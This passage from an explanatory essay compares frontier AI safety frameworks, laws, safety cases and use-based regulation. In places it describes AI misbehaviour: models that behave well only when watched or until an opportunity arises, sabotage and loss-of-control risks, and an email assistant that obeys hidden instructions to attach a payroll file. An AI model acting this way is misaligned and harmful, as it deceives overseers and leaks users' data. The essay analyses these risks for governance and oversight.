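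Under the Seoul text, a company has to decide how much risk is intolerable, as well as list dangerous capabilities, before it can say whether its safeguards are good enough. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the meantime, the companies were to define their own thresholds, with input from their home governments where appropriate.

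The idea has supporters well beyond the Western companies that first adopted it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the China-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from Chinese companies and from universities and institutes in several countries. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, but responding promptly instead when harms are frequent and spread fast. Karnofsky had similarly warned that if-then commitments do not suit risks that build up through many small incidents.

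### How three developers define thresholds and responses

The leading companies' frameworks now differ in what counts as a threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document first published in 2023. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

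| Developer | What counts as a threshold | What the developer must do | When it would hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons; replacing rare experts in developing new ones; the ability and access to carry out catastrophic sabotage; automating research, above all AI research | Maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons misuse; monitor its own AI development; publish regular reports on risk | Promises delay for models past the AI research threshold if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have strong safety measures that it does not yet match |
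| OpenAI, April 2025 | *High* (could amplify existing routes to severe harm) and *Critical* (could create new ones), for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, sufficient safeguards before deployment; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | *Critical capability levels* for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with exploratory levels for models that might undermine human control | Security matched to each level, and a written argument that the risk is acceptable | Withholds a model from general release until an internal body accepts the argument |

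The differences are clearest for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is as useful as giving each of the company's researchers a highly capable, mid-career engineering assistant. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reaching this threshold triggers security controls but not the misuse safeguards that the company requires for biology. Google DeepMind has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and a higher one for models that could replace any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost.

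Anthropic counts its threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In its example of doubling, computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

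On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this judgement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Under Anthropic's policy, development does not automatically stop when a model crosses the threshold. The company must get outside review if it redacts important parts of its risk report, and it promises to delay only in the competitive situations listed in the table, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

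OpenAI has applied its highest threshold without first demonstrating the danger. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests and assessments by experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Applying the threshold on that basis puts part of the burden of proof back on the developer, as the stricter rule in the Alder example does.

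### What a study of twelve frameworks found

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. For each company on each criterion, the team published a score, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

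Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall had causes other than a lack of scientific knowledge. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Any company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without solving a research problem, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

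Even a company combining all the best practices would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. That is a serious weakness in this approach, because a commitment about biological weapons does not cover a danger that no one has listed.

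Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept wide discretion over major decisions. The companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or promised to develop unspecified safeguards later. Some commitments had weakened between versions with no clear explanation. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools for improving risk management than as promises that outsiders can check.

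The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they did. They also reflect one view of good practice, since the team took its benchmark from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study and a longstanding critic of these policies. The grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the company's 34% does not describe the current document. But readers who reject the benchmark can still see when a commitment omits what would trigger a pause or who would order it.

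### What the laws require

Karnofsky expected in 2024 that voluntary commitments would come first, then formal standards and outside audits, and then regulation once the practices had matured, perhaps in about two years. California passed legislation after one year, before a system of standards or auditors was established. Several laws now refer to companies' frameworks, but they differ in whether a company must reach a level of safety or only publish and follow a plan.

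The European Union comes closest to requiring a level of safety. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the provider of a model with systemic risk has had to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to mitigate risk requires more than following a plan, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain.

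Under the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, the company makes the first judgment about whether a model's risks are acceptable. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each risk, it sets criteria for what is acceptable, including measurable tiers and a safety margin. If a model fails those criteria, the company must take further measures, such as restricting, delaying or withdrawing it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

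Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore challenge a company's own judgement of how much risk is acceptable, but the limit will remain uncertain until it has challenged some of those judgements.

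California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, secure their weights and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

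A law that requires companies to publish safety plans and follow them can discourage precise promises, because they are easier to break than vague ones. It may also lead a company to keep its voluntary ambitions separate from its legal commitments. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. But publication lets journalists, investors and rival companies compare the plans, and shows legislators which safeguards at least one developer considers practical.

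New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a safety standard, though prosecutors and courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also builds on published frameworks.

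### Campos's objection and the replies

Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023), had criticised the approach within a month of METR's proposal. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he objected that the policies skip the first steps of standard risk management. The standard practice is to state how much risk is tolerable, in likelihood and severity, then search systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate each risk, and reduce the risks until the total is tolerable. Companies had instead started with a few worrying capabilities, he argued, and never said what level of risk their thresholds were supposed to prevent.

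Campos took an example from METR's material that set the danger level at a model that made most people with a life-sciences degree as effective at developing bioweapons as specialists with doctorates. He asked why the line should be most of them, and whether 10% would be acceptable. Nobody can answer without saying how likely an attack would then be and what likelihood society will accept. He made a similar complaint about Anthropic's statement that a certain class of model was "unlikely" to survive on its own outside the company. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, which are very different risks.

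An invented example shows how a stated tolerance would work. Suppose that the chance of a foreign state stealing a model this year is 20%, that the chance of a terrorist group then obtaining it is 5%, and that the chance of that group then carrying out a catastrophic attack is 2%. The annual risk by this route is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. If the tolerated level were one in 10,000, the developer would have to do something that at least halved the risk, such as making theft half as likely. Without a tolerated level, it can only say that its security has improved.

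One reply is that such figures would be guesses. Karnofsky acknowledged huge open questions about the size of these risks, and Anthropic still says it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Campos answers that nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, with too few accidents to calculate failure rates, and made estimates anyway. The US nuclear regulator now requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. AI companies could similarly combine forecasts from several kinds of expert.

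But experts on reactors could at least study the pumps and valves that might fail. When Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew about models in Anthropic's next danger class, they put the annual chance of human extinction at several percent, and as high as 5%. A group with different views might have given a figure thousands of times smaller. Campos wanted an independent body to choose a representative panel, which would prevent a company from picking convenient forecasters but would not make the panel agree. Stating the tolerated risk as a number would still expose disagreement that the word "unlikely" conceals.

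Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed with Campos that the existing policies were insufficient. He had argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that governments should enact good versions of these policies as a first step. In his reply to Campos, he said the real disagreement was about politics. He thought early laws would make stronger ones easier to pass, and that AI's growing economic importance would keep creating opportunities to pass them. Campos feared that dangerous models would arrive before governments had time to revise a weak framework.

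Later events partly support each of them. Legislators got further opportunities, and the European duties go well beyond a voluntary policy. But SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let companies choose their own thresholds, and neither law specifies how much risk is acceptable. New York's legislature had voted for a substantive standard, but amendments removed it before the law took effect, so an early law does not reliably lead to a stronger one.

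Campos was also troubled by what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a company might continue past its limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead, as long as it had tried every other way to prevent the danger and had told its board, employees and government that its work was no longer safe. METR reasoned that if only careful developers paused, the most reckless could end up in front. Campos replied that every company considers itself one of the good ones, so any of them could invoke the clause.

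The argument from competition is now central to Anthropic's policy, which no longer promises that the company will meet its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what its rivals do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about competitive pressure than to keep promises that a company would not honour, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic did move closer to Campos's position in one respect, by requiring its new risk reports to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. But the company makes that judgement after assessing the risk, without committing to a limit beforehand.

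Campos's objection does not rule out if-then commitments. The framework that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark keeps them, but derives each threshold and its matching safeguards from a stated risk tolerance. A government could set the same tolerance for every developer, which would also weaken the excuse that a rival accepts more risk.

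## The case for a written safety argument judged on its merits

Certification requires deciding in advance which standards a model must meet, and if-then commitments require deciding which capabilities will trigger safeguards. Supporters of *safety cases* would decide less in advance. The developer writes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it.

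The safety case comes from British engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Regulators elsewhere still mostly told companies how to design their plants. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every design rule without asking whether the whole plant was safe. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and from 1992 British regulations required offshore operators to produce safety cases. Railway operators later came under similar rules. In these industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a company to build or operate, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They acknowledge that there is little empirical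 evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

### What a safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The scope describes the model, its safeguards, its users and the assumptions the case depends on. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software, and for some further training. If the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new case. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as test results or a red team's report. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

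The sketch's objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. As with the safety limit for airliners, no developer could establish by observation that it had met this objective. The argument therefore has to connect testable facts, such as a model's failure at a laboratory task, to a conclusion that no one can test directly.

A company's safety framework covers all its models, whereas a safety case covers one. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must both show that it followed its framework and explain why a model below the framework's thresholds poses an acceptable risk. Campos found this explanation missing from company policies.

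### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and his co-authors, sorts safety arguments into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One can argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (*inability*), in jail (*control*), or honest (*trustworthiness*). If none of these applies, the head of the security service may give an assurance that the diamond is secure (*deference*).

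An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A control argument is that filters, monitoring or isolation prevent harm from a model that might be dangerous if unrestricted. A trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could do otherwise. This is hard to support, because a rare input may cause bad behaviour that no test revealed, or the model may be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy.

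Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in order as models improve. They rate capability tests, the usual basis for an inability argument, as practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to very capable systems. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities the tests are meant to detect. None of the sixteen arguments they examine gets top marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very capable systems.

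### Affirmative safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose making the method a legal duty. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stayed below every limit. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. A real rule would also have to specify the period each limit covers. Campos, a co-author, wanted companies to state their risk tolerance, but under this scheme the regulator would state it.

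The developer could offer evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. An examiner might test whether the developer understands a model's internal workings by presenting it with a hundred models, some of which follow instructions only when watched. The developer would have to identify these in situations where all the models produce identical outputs. Wasil and colleagues admitted in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Requiring developers to show affirmative safety could therefore amount to a ban on models too capable for an inability argument.

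### A worked argument about novices and pathogens

Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical assistant from the first section, wants to argue that Alder cannot materially help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer defines "materially" as raising a novice's chance of completing the hardest step by at least 25 percentage points. The argument's top claim is that Alder will stay below this limit for the next six months.

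The developer repeats its study with 200 people in each group, after removing Alder's training to refuse dangerous requests. The success rates are the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain now runs from about 4 to 21 points, entirely below the limit.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless task in the study is a fair substitute for the hardest step | Specialists map the route to a pathogen, find where novices fail, and match the task to that step | Alder gives more help with a step that the specialists overlooked |
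| Alder adds less than 25 points on that task | The study, plus further tests after engineers train Alder on experts' demonstrations | An attacker gets more out of Alder than the participants and engineers did |
| Alder will not become much more helpful within six months | Secure weights, no further training, and new tests whenever better software appears | Someone steals the weights and trains the model further |

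The assumption most likely to fail is that participants in the study got as much help from Alder as an attacker would. A participant might use it for a few days, while an attacker could spend months on it and borrow tricks from other people. If that extra effort added five points, the upper end of the interval would exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues also consider this step hard to justify, because a red team will never think of every strategy. Alder's margin of less than four points leaves little room for the strategies a red team misses.

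Confidence also falls as the argument has more subclaims. If the three subclaims are independent, a reviewer who is 95% sure of each can be only about 86% sure that all of them hold (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reviewer would need to be about 98% sure of each subclaim.

Anthropic can no longer make this kind of argument for its leading models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Anthropic therefore relies on filters and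 other safeguards, which makes its case a control argument.

### Templates and actual cases

Researchers have written more templates than finished cases. Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is an early template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that it gives evidence for one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't argue why that evidence is sufficient. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have also sketched a control safety case.

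Feakins and colleagues offer a sample safety case that covers deceptive models and help with weapons, including biological ones. Their main criticism of earlier work is that developers test a finished model and call it safe because they find nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it stayed in the air during tests. Their case therefore includes choices made before and during training, such as limiting what a model learns about weapons, as well as monitoring after release. But they take their evidence from published research rather than the record of one model, so the case illustrates how to structure a safety argument without showing that any system is safe. They also point out that AI lacks industry standards like those that engineers in other fields use to derive specific safety requirements.

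In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic wrote a safety case arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own, was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report externally. Anthropic (2025) withheld some passages from the public but showed them to METR and to an internal team that stress-tests its safety claims, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

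A second sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about the risks of any model above its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed it without subjective judgements, so the company wrote the report anyway. After seeing a revised version, METR found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

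### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Later that month, Anthropic committed in its policy to publishing such a document, called a *risk report*, every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than models in earlier reports. It must describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. The company must also disclose where its practice departed from what it had described in the previous report.

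If part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If the comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve it too.

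The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusion. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion of the evidence, reasoning and redactions, but they cannot block a release.

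METR (2026) reviewed one part of the first report, published in February. In that part, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor at giving calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before it could fully automate it.

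METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company could keep such automation secret. A regulator judging the argument on its merits should have sent it back, even though the conclusion was probably right. The review prompted improvements, and METR published a second version to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

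### The Nimrod crash and the search for confirming evidence

Critics object that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the ministry's team accepted the safety case.

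Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has warned that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development onwards.

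Anthropic's first risk report had a gap of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biology filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people used those platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low". A control argument depends on the controls being switched on, and a reviewer who saw only the written case could not have known that these were off.

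Outsiders can spot other omissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought it odd that Anthropic's August report still left cyberattacks out of its core threats.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with *risk cases* so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and have independent experts write a risk case against it. The two sides would argue before the evaluators, much as outside experts debate a drug at the FDA's advisory meetings, and regulators would fund the critics to put in at least as much expert effort as the developer. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was meant to replace the developer's document, so this rejection is weak evidence against adding a risk case written by independent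 experts. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking each case after release and to withdraw approval if its assumptions fail.

Outsiders can also write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. Anthropic tried something closer to a deference argument for its August report, giving a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asking whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The Next Web reported that Claude called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism. Regulators could not give Claude's favourable judgement much weight, because the report concerned the safety of Claude models.

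### How a safety case differs from a certificate

A safety case resembles an application for certification, because the developer bears the burden of proof and the conclusion covers only a stated scope. They differ mainly in what the reviewer checks. An aircraft inspector compares a design with agreed standards, while the reviewer of a safety case must decide whether the developer chose the right tests and whether the results justify the developer's conclusion.

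Buhl and colleagues see advantages in this for AI. A developer can adopt a better test without waiting for a regulator to rewrite its rules, and the people who know the system best have to work out how to make it safe. However, two reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same case, outsiders may not be allowed to read it, and a reviewer who relies on judgement has more room to favour a company. Buhl and colleagues think that safety cases suit industries with high risks, a few wealthy developers and rules that are hard to write, and that frontier AI probably meets most of these conditions.

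A regulator can also ask for safety cases without having the power to reject them. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim measure to give officials experience before they take on enforcement. Anthropic's reviewers are in a similar position. METR published its criticism of the argument about automated research in May 2026, about three months after the company released Opus 4.6.

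## The case against regulating by a verdict on the model

Certificates, thresholds and safety cases all lead to a judgement about a model, even when the judgement covers only some uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think regulators should mostly judge something other than the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without first describing who is using it, for what, and with what protections. People who accept this argument would regulate how customers use AI, supervise the companies that develop it, or strengthen society's defences.

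### The same output in different hands

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a project deadline, and the criminal never has to show the model the page. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Better training would not solve this, because an honest request and a criminal one can be identical. If one in 10,000 requests for a deadline reminder email comes from a criminal, a model that refuses them all turns away 9,999 honest users for each criminal, and the criminal can still write the email without the model.

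Disinformation raises the same problem, because even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. In biology, most of what an attacker would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. In a more recent example from computer security, the SANS Institute reports that Katie Moussouris read the research behind a 2026 export-control directive against a frontier model and concluded that the model had found flaws, fixed them and tested the fix, as defenders do every day.

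Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for some outputs, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They would keep red-teaming but change its purpose. Because they think any model can be misused, they say testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who have to stop them. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds a powerful hacking system from its own model may discover a danger that it can't fix and would have to admit to.

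### One assistant, two sets of permissions

A model's permissions can matter as much as its users. Suppose a company uses a model to answer its email. Attackers send it 1,000 messages a year with hidden instructions to attach the payroll file to the reply, and the model follows 1% of them. If the model sends its own replies, the company leaks the file ten times a year. If the model only drafts replies, and the employee who checks them catches nine bad drafts in ten, the company leaks the file once a year. If the company also sets its mail server to block attachments to outside addresses, the file doesn't leak by this route.

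The model is the same in all three cases, so testing it alone would give the same 1% each time. The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* explains that engineers in other fields pass or fail a part for a given application, according to what the larger system requires.

However, the 1% rate at which the model obeys hidden instructions also matters. If the developer trained the model to obey only 0.1% of them, leaks would fall tenfold for every customer that lets the assistant send email, including those that never thought about mail servers. Cullen O'Keefe made the general point in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argued that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

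### Rules on uses

A use-based law regulates what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Colorado's governor signed one, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI law before that law took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law imposes transparency and documentation duties, and gives consumers rights, when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about them. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education among the areas covered. The same general-purpose model would therefore fall under the law when it ranks job applicants but not when it plans a holiday. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

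Use-based rules can be a heavy burden because so many people use AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, discusses a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to services or employment. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Colorado's original law also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law requires neither and limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

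These laws suit lenders and employers, which regulators can find and which have lawyers to help them comply. They do much less to prevent catastrophic misuse. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and a person prepared to commit it will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. If a model can effectively help an untrained person grow and spread a pathogen, that help has almost no legitimate use for a regulator to distinguish from misuse. Once the weights are public, an attacker can also run the model on private hardware, where regulators cannot see how it is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive would arise during training, and that customers could seldom detect it.

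### Rules on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. Their sample wording for a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking. A drug on a pharmacy shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound product risky. The United States therefore approves drugs one by one but regulates many financial firms as institutions.

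Supervising the whole company would cover dangers that a review of each model could miss. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. If a developer had a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model with some, a reviewer who examined each separately could pass both.

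Under this scheme, a developer might report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or selling, and report any especially risky decision between those regular reports. Nobody would have to decide how much retraining turns an old model into a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe rules ranging from disclosure, through mandatory risk officers and auditors, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but they do not say how strict the rules should be.

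They also warn against making a dangerous capability the condition for regulation, because a company would then have a reason not to look for one. This is a serious objection to a threshold approach that leaves testing to the developer. It is weaker when the law requires the tests, or when an inconclusive result counts as crossing the threshold.

A company could try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. Cheap imitation is a harder problem. If companies well behind the frontier can build models that help with weapons, a $1 billion spending threshold will not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, and say society would then need to invest massively in protecting its infrastructure.

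Supervising the company doesn't remove the need to judge models either. Suppose an inspector learns that a well-run developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The inspector has to decide whether this model is too dangerous to publish, however well the company is run. A regulator that waits for the next periodic report will be too late, because nobody can recall published weights.

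### Investing in defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most protections where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that society has already adapted to software that finds security flaws far faster than any unaided person. Anyone could download these tools, and they mostly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such transitions can be painful, as when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early years.

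Critics of this approach doubt that governments can keep a dangerous capability out of attackers' hands for long, because models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2023 report that called mandatory tests premature, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the gap closes because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the best model costs more to train each year. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later, so restricting it indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls.

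Toner calls the time between foreseeing a capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. If defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts, society is exposed for the difference. For example, if tests give 18 months' warning and the defences take 36 months to build, the exposure lasts 18 months. If developers hold back the capability for another six months, the exposure falls to 12 months, provided that no rival releases an equivalent. Delay is therefore useful even if the capability will eventually spread, but only if governments use the time to build defences.

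The second half of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks. For biological attacks, it recommends requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders and customers, monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens, and stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks. For cyberattacks, it recommends sending engineers to help water utilities and regional hospitals, and keeping a reserve of electricity grid equipment that cannot be replaced quickly. It also proposes that the national cybersecurity agency handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, and deal with each in under a week.

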